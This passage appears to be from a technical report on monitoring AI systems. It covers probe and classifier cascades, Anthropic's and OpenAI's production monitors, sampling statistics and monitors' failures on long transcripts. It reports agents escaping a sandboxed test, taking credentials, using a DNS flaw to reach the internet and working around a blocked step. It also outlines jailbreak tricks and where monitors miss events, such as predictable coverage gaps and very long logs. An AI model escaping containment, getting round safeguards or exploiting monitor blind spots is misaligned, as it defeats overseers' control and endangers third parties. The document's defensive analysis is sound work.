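The probe makes 35 errors on its own, and the text monitor makes 28. A cascade that sends only the 100 uncertain cases to the text monitor makes 15 errors, 5 from the probe and 10 from the text monitor, and uses a tenth of the text monitor's compute. Sending more cases would add errors, because the text monitor is less accurate than the probe on the remaining cases. The benefit depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If the text monitor were also more accurate where the probe is confident, sending it every case would give the fewest errors.

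Kramár and colleagues tested this kind of cascade on prompts that might ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They combined their preferred probe, which averages over short windows, with a prompted Gemini model. In the simplest version, they sent the Gemini model every prompt whose probe score was within a fixed distance of the probe's decision threshold. They got better results by choosing the upper and lower limits of that range separately.

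When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower overall error than either the probe (2.6%) or Flash (2.0%). The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its inference cost. Sending 8% of average-length prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, so the 8% and one-fiftieth figures presumably describe different settings or prompts of different lengths.

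The cascade's gain in accuracy over Flash is uncertain, and much less well established than its saving in compute. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, and the researchers found the lowest point on each curve by trying many settings on the test data. They argue that this is harmless because they varied only one parameter, but it would still make the cascade look slightly better than it is.

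The two monitors did make different mistakes:

| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using published jailbreaks, missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks spread over several messages, missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations, flagged | 19.7% | 11.5% |

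A jailbreak is a prompting trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Flash was better at recognising disguised attacks, while the probe was less likely to flag ordinary security work as an attack. An attack disguised as a story often gets a low probe score, and a cascade then never sends it to Flash. The researchers write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

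A more expensive second stage sometimes did worse. Cascades with Gemini 2.5 Flash beat those with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even with Pro's reasoning tokens left out of its cost. Pro flagged fewer harmless prompts than Flash but missed more attacks in every category.

Letting the probe alone decide the highest-scoring cases is risky when events are rare. In the earlier calculation, a probe score with a likelihood ratio of 55 produced about 1,800 false alarms for each real case. Operators of busy services should usually send even the highest-scoring cases to the text monitor and let the probe decide only the low-scoring ones. The cascade can still raise fewer false alarms than the text monitor alone, because a case must score as suspicious on both monitors.

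### Extra computation inside one probe

A cascade does not need a second model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, developed a probe that does more computation on hard cases. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts with an ordinary linear score and can add terms that depend on combinations of entries in the activation. With z as the average activation of a prompt, the score up to degree n is

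s = b + w · z + Σ_{k=2..n} Σ_{r=1..R} λ_{k,r} (u_{k,r} · z)^k

The first two terms are the linear probe. For each higher degree k, the formula adds R more weighted sums of the activation, each raised to the power k and multiplied by a learned weight λ. Squaring a weighted sum produces products of pairs of entries, so the second-degree terms can respond to two entries being high together. The researchers used R = 64 and went up to degree 5.

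After computing each degree's terms, the classifier turns the score s into a probability and stops if the result is near 0 or 1. Suppose the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.9. A linear score of −3 gives a probability of 0.05, so the classifier labels the prompt harmless and stops. A linear score of 0.4 gives 0.60, so the classifier computes the second-degree terms. If these add 1.1, the probability rises to 0.82, and if the third-degree terms add another 1.0, it reaches 0.92. The classifier then labels the prompt harmful without computing the fourth- and fifth-degree terms.

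Stopping early works only if the shorter versions are good classifiers. The researchers therefore trained the linear probe first and froze its weights, then trained the second-degree terms to improve on it, froze those, and so on. When they trained the whole polynomial at once, the shorter versions were unreliable.

They tested it on harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, a large safety dataset with many prompts written to get around safeguards. The table gives F1 scores for four models.

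| Model | Linear probe, test | Full polynomial, test | Full polynomial, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0% | 88.9% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2% | 84.5% | 97.2% |

Overall, the polynomial was at most 1.4 percentage points better than the linear probe, although its accuracy gain reached 10% for certain categories of harm. Adding more terms did not always improve the result. With suitable stopping rules, the cascade was often about as accurate as the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe did.

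The difference between the last two columns matters more. F1 was 9 to 13 points lower on the separate test set than on the validation prompts, which came from the same collection as the training prompts. Extra terms recovered little of that loss. A cascade inside a probe also can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, because it stops as soon as the probe is confident.

The compute saved is not much use to most operators either. For an activation with 8,192 entries, each extra degree takes about a million operations, so all four take about 4 million for the whole prompt. Averaging the activations of a 1,000-token prompt takes twice as many. A 70-billion-parameter model uses more than 30,000 times as many operations on a single token as the four extra degrees use on the whole prompt, so computing every term for every prompt would add very little to an operator's total compute. The method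 is best seen as a slightly better probe. Oldfield and colleagues point out that an operator could add a language model after it as a final stage.

### Anthropic's production cascade

Anthropic uses its Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are text monitors trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that each work on most harmful questions in a subject.

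*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes four versions of a classifier system. The oldest used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's response. Attackers defeated it by scattering pieces of a harmful question through computer code for the model to reassemble, or by having the model use code words that looked innocent without the prompt. Such tricks also made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

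The researchers then replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. This made code words easier to recognise but took 50% more compute. To reduce this, they put a classifier about one-third the size in front and sent only the exchanges it flagged as suspicious, around 10% of traffic, to a larger one. They set the smaller classifier's threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests, prioritising recall over saving compute.

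The smaller classifier still had to process every exchange. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the smaller one uses about 0.33, and escalating 10% of exchanges to the larger one adds 0.1, so screening accounts for about 77% of the total. The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe on all of the model's layers. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls from about 0.43 units per exchange to 0.055, consistent with the reported eightfold saving.

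| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

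The headline saving of about 40-fold compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four. Compared with the separate prompt and response classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold. Part of the 40-fold saving is unrelated to cascades, because newer models and more efficient software had already cut the compute needed to run the larger classifier to a third. The remaining factor of about 14 comes from using that classifier on fewer cases.

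The original Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 added 23% to inference compute. If the separate classifiers in the table add about as much, the final system would add about 0.8%, which would fit within a 1% compute limit.

When the probe escalates an exchange, its score still counts towards the decision:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are on the scale used before the logistic function. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, which points slightly towards harm, although the classifier alone would have labelled the exchange harmless. Cunningham and colleagues compared combinations of monitors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. Adding the probe to the larger classifier helped much more than adding the smaller classifier. The two classifiers tended to agree, while the probe's scores were less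 closely related to theirs and so added more information. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, an error the classifier can help correct.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. The system ran in shadow mode, meaning its developers recorded what it would have refused. The classifier therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalated. The refusal rate is much lower than the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers, but slightly higher than the 0.036% of the cascade without a probe. On the example service, it would mean 5,000 refusals a day. Unless real attempts were common, almost all of these would presumably affect innocent users.

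To test security, Anthropic paid people to try to make the systems answer eight harmful questions. It counted a strategy as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give. In about 1,700 hours of attempts on the final system, people found one such strategy, and none that got answers to all eight questions.

This is good evidence, because the attackers could adapt to the whole cascade instead of replaying old attacks. The ranking of the four systems is less certain because they protected different Claude models, and the rewards and questions changed between rounds. If all four had been equally hard to break, 198,000 attempts would have produced 2.5 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 30% chance of one or none. Experts working outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the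 cascade that had no probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The final system is probably at least as secure as its predecessors while using a small fraction of the compute, but the test can't show that it is several times more secure.

The first stage can also filter by topic instead of looking for attacks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation is about biology, followed by a slower check on those that are. A topic is easier to recognise than bad intentions, so this filter should miss fewer attacks, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as those of biology students, to the slower check.

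### OpenAI's layered system

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it added activation classifiers for sensitive subjects to two models, Sol and Terra. According to the system card, these classifiers can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, describes the process as a cascade in which suspicious activations pause the response while a separate check runs. OpenAI's other automated systems look for patterns that only show up across conversations. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but acknowledges that they can also obstruct harmless users, who can retry their prompts on a less capable model.

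These safeguards mostly concern misuse by customers, but an incident in July 2026 involved OpenAI's own agents. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), agents running an internal research model escaped from a cybersecurity test that should have kept them off the internet. They coordinated through an improvised message board, ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtained credentials. OpenAI had not turned on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those tests, so nothing was scoring the activity and no threshold or probe could have helped.

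OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a new system in which activation classifiers score every token the model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more compute. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

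OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent writing 50 tokens a second produces 90,000 tokens in half an hour, so it could do a lot before anyone stops it. Anthropic's classifiers and those on Sol and Terra can intervene during a response, but they look for a narrower range of harms.

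OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. If the activation classifiers resemble the probes in published studies, they can account for almost none of this. If the investigators used as much compute per token as the monitored model, 20% would be enough to read about one token in five. Anthropic's cascade seems to need a far smaller share, but its task is very different. Anthropic uses a small model to check single exchanges for a few dangerous subjects, while OpenAI reviews long agent runs for many kinds of unauthorised behaviour.

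OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, divides the system into four layers. Press reports describe what each one does:

| Layer | What it examines |
|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's activations, with thresholds set to catch as much as possible |
| 1: model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had |
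| 2: investigative agent | The agent's whole history, if needed, including by running code in an isolated environment |
| 3: automated investigation | For sensitive workloads, the transcript alongside network logs and other system records |

Layer 2 has a security investigator, which looks for cases that need someone to intervene, such as an agent leaving its isolated environment, and a separate alignment investigator, which looks for behaviour worth studying. Layer 3 compares the agent's account of its actions with the network traffic they caused, so it can catch something that a transcript alone would not show.

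The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. This sample is mainly useful for auditing what the probes miss. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the probes flag 10% of traffic and catch 90% of events, the sample increases the reviewer's workload by almost half, from 10% to 14.5% of traffic, but raises the share of events that reach the reviewer only from 90% to 90.5%.

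Some of the most important workloads skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, these include reinforcement learning runs on frontier models and internal use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would flag too much of this traffic to save any compute. Sending everything to the reviewer removes the risk that a probe will miss an event, which is sensible where a miss could be very harmful.

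For these workloads, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window. Turns can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Diario TI reports that the system covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It covers most workloads for somewhat less capable models.

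OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says that in the replay, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that OpenAI reconstructed the events itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also knew about the incident when it expanded the monitors, so the replay is more like a test on training data than a test on a new attack. The replay still suggests that monitoring could have given the company ample time to respond, if someone had acted on the alert.

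The other detection happened during live training in September. A model exploited a flaw in the handling of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation.

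This account also comes from OpenAI, but it is better evidence than the replay because the company did not know in advance what the model would do. However, neither case can be used to estimate recall, because both are successes and an escape that every layer missed would not appear in the company's list of detections.

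## What is missed when logs are sampled or too long to read well?

An operator who can't have a text monitor read every log can have it read a random sample instead. Sampling works well for measuring common behaviour, but a small sample will almost certainly miss an event that happens only once. A monitor that reads every log can still miss events, because text monitors overlook more in very long logs and some events can be recognised only by connecting steps that are far apart.

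### The chance that a sample contains an event

If an operator reads each case with probability p, an event stays out of the sample with probability 1 − p. If there are k separate events, all of them stay out with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of reading at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For this to reach 95%, (1 − p)^k has to fall to 0.05, which requires

k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Sampling rate | Chance of reading a single event | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 | Events needed for a 95% chance |
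|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | about 15,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | over 99.99% | 11 |

The example service has 10 million conversations and 100 events a day. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the monitor would have to read 300,000 conversations over 15 days to have a 95% chance of reading even one event. If it recognises only half of the events it reads, it would need 30 days to have the same chance of catching one.

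A random sample of logs is more likely to include an event that happens often. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published by the security blog ai.rud.is, UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, and in ten of the runs a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet. Reading 31 of the 122 runs at random would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

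The other set is Anthropic's. A letter to the company from the office of US Representative Greg Casar refers to a review of 141,006 runs and to three incidents. A reviewer would have had to read 63% of the runs, or about 89,000, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three incidents.

Common behaviour is much easier to measure than rare behaviour. If an agent ignores an instruction in 5% of its runs, a random sample of 2,000 runs will usually give an estimate between 4% and 6%. The accuracy is about the same whether the agent has completed 200,000 runs or 20 million, because it depends almost entirely on the number of runs in the sample.

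### What a random audit can prove

A monitor's alarms don't reveal how many events it misses. To estimate that number, an operator can take a random sample of the cases that the monitor did not flag and have someone read them more carefully. If there are N unflagged cases and the reviewer finds m events among n of them, the estimated number of missed events is

N × m/n

If a monitor on the example service flags 10,000 conversations a day, about 9.99 million go unflagged. A reviewer who reads 20,000 of these and finds two events would estimate that the monitor misses about 1,000 events a day. Because that estimate is based on only two events, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 120 to 3,600.

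A sampled audit can find no missed events even when the monitor misses many. By the 3/n rule, if a reviewer reads 20,000 of a day's conversations and finds no missed events, this shows with 95% confidence only that the monitor missed fewer than about 1,500 that day. If the monitor correctly flagged 90 events, its recall could be anywhere from 6% to 100%. To show that it misses fewer than ten a day, the reviewer would have to read about 3 million conversations without finding a missed event. At 20,000 a day, that would take 150 days, and the result would hold only if the rate of missed events stayed constant.

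The upper bound on missed events is always about 3 divided by the sampling rate. OpenAI's random check of 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag could therefore lower the bound to about 60 events over the period the check covers.

All of this assumes that the reviewer recognises every event. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, both the estimate and the bound double. If the reviewer cannot recognise a kind of event, the audit provides no information about it, however many cases it covers. An operator can test the reviewer by adding transcripts with known events to the workload, but this only measures recall for the kinds of event that someone thought to add.

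Reviewers' false alarms also distort the estimate. A reviewer who wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would flag 20 in a sample of 20,000, and scaling these up would add 10,000 to the estimated number of missed events. Someone has to confirm each finding before the operator scales it up.

### Reading suspicious cases more often

An operator can improve the odds by sampling suspicious cases at a higher rate. Simply counting the events in such a sample would then exaggerate how common they are. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard correction in 1952. If case i had a probability πᵢ of entering the sample, each event found counts as 1/πᵢ events:

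estimated total = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the events found

An event with a 10% chance of selection counts as ten events when selected, so it adds one event to the estimate on average. The estimate is therefore right on average whatever selection rates the operator chooses, as long as none is zero.

The next table compares two ways of reading roughly 20,000 of the service's daily conversations. It assumes that 75 of the 100 events are among the 1% of conversations with the highest probe scores, as with the stronger probe in the earlier cascade example.

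| | Same rate for all | More from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate | 0.2% | 10% of the top 1%, 0.1% of the rest |
| Conversations read | 20,000 | 19,900 |
| Chance of reading at least one event | 18% | over 99.9% |
| Standard deviation of the estimated total | 223 | 160 |

Unequal sampling makes finding an event almost certain but improves the estimate much less. On most days, the sample contains none of the 25 low-scoring events, and the estimate is about 75. On about one day in 40, it contains one, which adds 1,000 to the estimate. An operator who mainly wants to find events should concentrate on the highest scores, while one who wants to know how many there are has to devote more of the review budget to cases that look harmless.

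Engineers who run large distributed systems face a similar choice about traces, which record everything that a single request sets off. *Sample AI traces at 100% without sampling everything*, a blog post from Sentry, which sells application monitoring, describes head-based sampling. In this method, the software decides whether to keep a trace before the run starts, so it keeps either the whole agent run or none of it. According to the post, the records needed to debug a failed tool call were often missing at a sampling rate of 10%.

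The alternative is tail-based sampling, where the software holds each trace until it ends and then keeps or discards it. An operator could keep every run with a blocked action, an unusual error or a high probe score, plus a random share of the others. This requires storing everything temporarily, which for an agent may mean holding records for days.

Storing all the text is usually affordable, since a month of the example service's conversations takes up only about 1.2 TB. The operator can then have the text monitor read only a sample. If a later discovery makes an unread log look suspicious, the log is still available.

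### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models. As ai.rud.is summarises it, two text monitors read different shares of the traffic after the fact:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Response only | All |
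| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a large impact, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and response | 0.02%, not consistently |

Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 reads both the prompts and the responses. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Opus 4.8 also checks everything that Opus 4.6 flags. About half of the tokens from agent software reach Opus 4.8 at some point. This is well above 25%, probably because a call late in a run also contains the earlier steps.

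These priorities are sensible, since a tool call can do more damage than a paragraph of text. But each event found at the 0.2% sampling rate represents about 500 events, and each one found at the 0.02% rate represents about 5,000. Anthropic also excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring. Weighting can't correct for that, although the company logs most of the excluded traffic and could examine it later.

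Both ai.rud.is and Diario TI (2026) report that the incidents from Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations fell within the traffic sampled at 0.2%. thezvi points out that Anthropic did not notice its models had breached real websites until events at OpenAI prompted it to do a large retrospective review.

This is unsurprising, because if each of the three incidents had a single chance of selection, the probability that the sample included at least one of them would be 0.6%. If the monitor instead sampled individual calls, and each incident left evidence in 100 of them, the probability would rise to about 45%, but Opus 4.8 would still have had to recognise the evidence.

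Few of the monitors' alarms reach a person. A second stage filters out common false positives and summarises the remaining transcripts. Researchers then review about 50 a week. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but thezvi notes that in two cases it also removed most of the true positives. METR, which reviewed the report, criticised the human review for lagging by days, according to Diario TI.

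The figures describe the system as of mid-July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, says the company had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August, and that a separate system checked their actions before execution. Monitors that review transcripts afterward flagged one or two per thousand, and about 50 cases a week still went to people.

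### Gaps that nobody planned

A random gap in coverage is fairly harmless if the same kind of event keeps happening. If a monitor skips a random 10% of traffic, the chance that it skips all of ten separate events is one in 10 billion. But if it always skips the same 10%, such as everything from one internal tool, and all ten events happen there, it will miss all of them. The operator's statistics will still look normal because they cover only the traffic that the monitor receives.

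Unintended gaps may also contain more than their share of events. Engineers are most likely to forget to connect the monitoring for new tools, unusual configurations and one-off experiments, and agents may be more likely to do something unexpected in those settings. A predictable gap is worse than a random one if a model can work out where it is.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot review, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

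Anthropic discovered a much larger gap in its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for biological weapons blocked nothing on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of alerts, so no alerts would have appeared whether or not anyone misused the models.

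Anthropic still had the transcripts, so Claude Sonnet 5 could check them afterwards. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Sonnet flagged 1,197 of the 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's own staff had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. People read those 62 and a sample of 30 deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

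This is good evidence against widespread, obvious misuse. The sample of 30 is weak evidence by itself, because even a random sample of that size with no concerning conversations would be compatible with about 35 among the 378 tests. The bigger uncertainty is how much Sonnet missed in the exchanges it did not flag, which only an audit of those exchanges could show.

In another of Anthropic's incidents, described by ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started several sub-agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company learned about the sub-agents from the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no transcript or other record that could confirm this.

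Operators can look for such gaps without knowing where they are by comparing two counts of the same traffic. The servers that run a model count the tokens they process, and the monitoring system counts the tokens it receives. If the totals differ by more than the planned exclusions and sampling would explain, some traffic is missing. Breaking the totals down by tool and team makes it easier to identify the missing traffic.

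### Text monitors on very long logs

Even a log that reaches the monitor in full may be too long for it to read well. Coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but developers rarely test monitors on transcripts longer than 100,000. *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined how monitors perform on longer transcripts.

The researchers created two kinds of test. In one, they added an obviously malicious action to a command in a real, harmless transcript from the coding agent Claude Code. In the other, they put harmless Claude Code activity before, or on both sides of, transcripts from an existing test set, MonitorBench, in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro whether each transcript contained harmful actions, using instructions similar to those Anthropic uses for its internal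 monitoring. They adjusted the wording for each model to keep false positives on clean transcripts below 2%.

Adding 800,000 tokens of harmless activity before the transcripts made the models miss malicious actions 2 to 30 times as often. Actions in the middle of a transcript were the hardest to find. When the MonitorBench transcripts had 500,000 harmless tokens before them and 100,000 after, a model that answered without reasoning first caught only 5% of the malicious actions.

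The comparison between lengths is more reliable than the comparison between models, because the researchers did not measure false positive rates precisely. The monitors also gave only yes-or-no answers, so some of the decline could come from their requiring stronger evidence to flag long transcripts, which an adjustable threshold might partly correct. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may do better. But Opus 4.6 was still one of Anthropic's two internal monitors in the summer of 2026, so the results apply to a system in use.

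None of the remedies fully solved the problem. Letting the models reason for longer usually helped, and it made Opus 4.6 much more resistant to the added text. Reminding the models after every tool call to look for malicious actions helped them find the obvious ones, but not the subtler MonitorBench attacks with 300,000 tokens on each side. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on transcripts with similar one-line attacks greatly improved its results on those attacks, but made no statistically significant difference on the MonitorBench attacks.

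Checking the transcript repeatedly as it grows also helped, because the monitor could see each action while it was still recent. This can take a lot of compute. For a 500,000-token run with 1,000 steps, rereading everything after each step means processing 250 million tokens. Rereading after every hundredth step takes 2.75 million, which is still 5.5 times the length of the run. Saving the monitor's intermediate results can avoid most of the rereading, but takes memory.

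Splitting the log into overlapping windows takes less compute. Nine windows of 100,000 tokens, each starting 50,000 tokens after the last, cover the same run and total 900,000 tokens. Any event that spans less than 50,000 tokens falls entirely within at least one window. As with token scores, the operator must set the alarm threshold for the whole run, not for a single window.

More text can make a monitor perform worse for reasons other than length. Diario TI reports that METR looked at an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 in which Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it had the model's reasoning and about 50% when it did not. The reasoning may have made the actions sound justified. One incident is not enough to conclude that monitors should ignore reasoning text, but an operator could run the monitor both with and without it.

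### Faster answers without written reasoning

Text monitors can also give a verdict straight away, without writing out any reasoning. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, had language models answer a question about a transcript with a single token, 1 for yes or 0 for no. The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

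score = P(1) / (P(1) + P(0))

This gives the operator an adjustable threshold in return for generating one token.

Martin and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3 models on such answers. Training on synthetic conversations about cyberattacks also made the models better at spotting dangerous actions by agents, with 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent transcripts. This is useful because developers have far more examples of harmful requests than of agents misbehaving.

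As a side effect of the training, a fine-tuned model learned to ignore new questions and answer the one it was trained on. When asked whether the user was French, it kept saying yes to conversations about cyberattacks. Further training on general instructions mostly fixed this, with only a slight loss of accuracy on the original task.

Reasoning before answering was still more accurate, and combining several attempts improved accuracy further. Surprisingly, the single-token training also improved answers given after reasoning, raising the 8-billion-parameter model's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94.

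A monitor that answers with a single token, without reasoning first, saves a larger share of its compute on short logs than on long ones. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning roughly doubles the monitor's work on a 1,000-token conversation but adds only about 1% on a 100,000-token log, although it also delays the answer. Reasoning also tends to improve recall on long logs, so single-token monitors are most useful for large numbers of short conversations.

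### Events that exist only as a sequence

In one of the runs that OpenAI described in July 2026, each step could look acceptable on its own. The model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to retrieve them. After a safeguard blocked the first attempt, the model pursued the same goal in other ways. It openly stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was working around the block.

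What made the later steps unacceptable was the earlier refusal, so a reader has to see both to recognise the event.

Sampling individual steps is particularly likely to miss this kind of event. If an operator needs three particular steps to recognise it and samples each step independently at a rate of 25%, the sample includes all three only 1.6% of the time. At 5%, it includes them in about one in 8,000 runs. Sampling whole runs at the same rates takes about the same amount of reading and gives a 25% or 5% chance of capturing all three steps.

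Splitting a log causes a similar problem. With the nine overlapping windows described above, two randomly chosen steps in a 500,000-token run fall within the same window only 28% of the time. An operator can reduce the problem by attaching to every window a short record of the agent's instructions, its permissions, and any actions that a safeguard blocked. This would probably have been enough in OpenAI's example, but it works only if the record includes the facts that later turn out to matter.

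Summaries carry information forward more flexibly, but the summariser has to decide what is important before anyone knows how the run ends. If it keeps each of the three necessary steps 80% of the time, about half of the summaries will include all three. Martin and Roger warn that a summariser can miss even a single dangerous action. Their single-token training made this less frequent, though they had not trained the models to summarise.

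OpenAI responded to its incidents by adding a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops and can pause it for the user to review. To test the new safeguards, the company replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out first. The rating seems too lenient, since the outcome depended on luck.

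The replays also did not always reproduce the original behaviour, and OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind. Reading the whole run is still the right approach for events like these, but text monitors do worst on long transcripts. An operator with enough compute could do both, reading overlapping windows for short events and the full run, with reasoning, for sequences.

Some attacks extend over many conversations. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because the individual requests in a hacking campaign may all look harmless. The company has also seen attackers use compromised customer accounts against the customers themselves, and it caught several of these cases only by looking across many requests.

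A random sample of requests will rarely reveal an attack spread across many of them. If an attacker makes 200 related requests and the operator samples 0.2% of traffic, the sample will include two or more of them only about 6% of the time. Sampling 0.2% of accounts instead would preserve the sequence but include this attacker only 0.2% of the time. A better option is to score every request with a probe and keep a running total for each account, much as CUSUM does for tokens. The text monitor can then read the stored history of the accounts with the highest totals.
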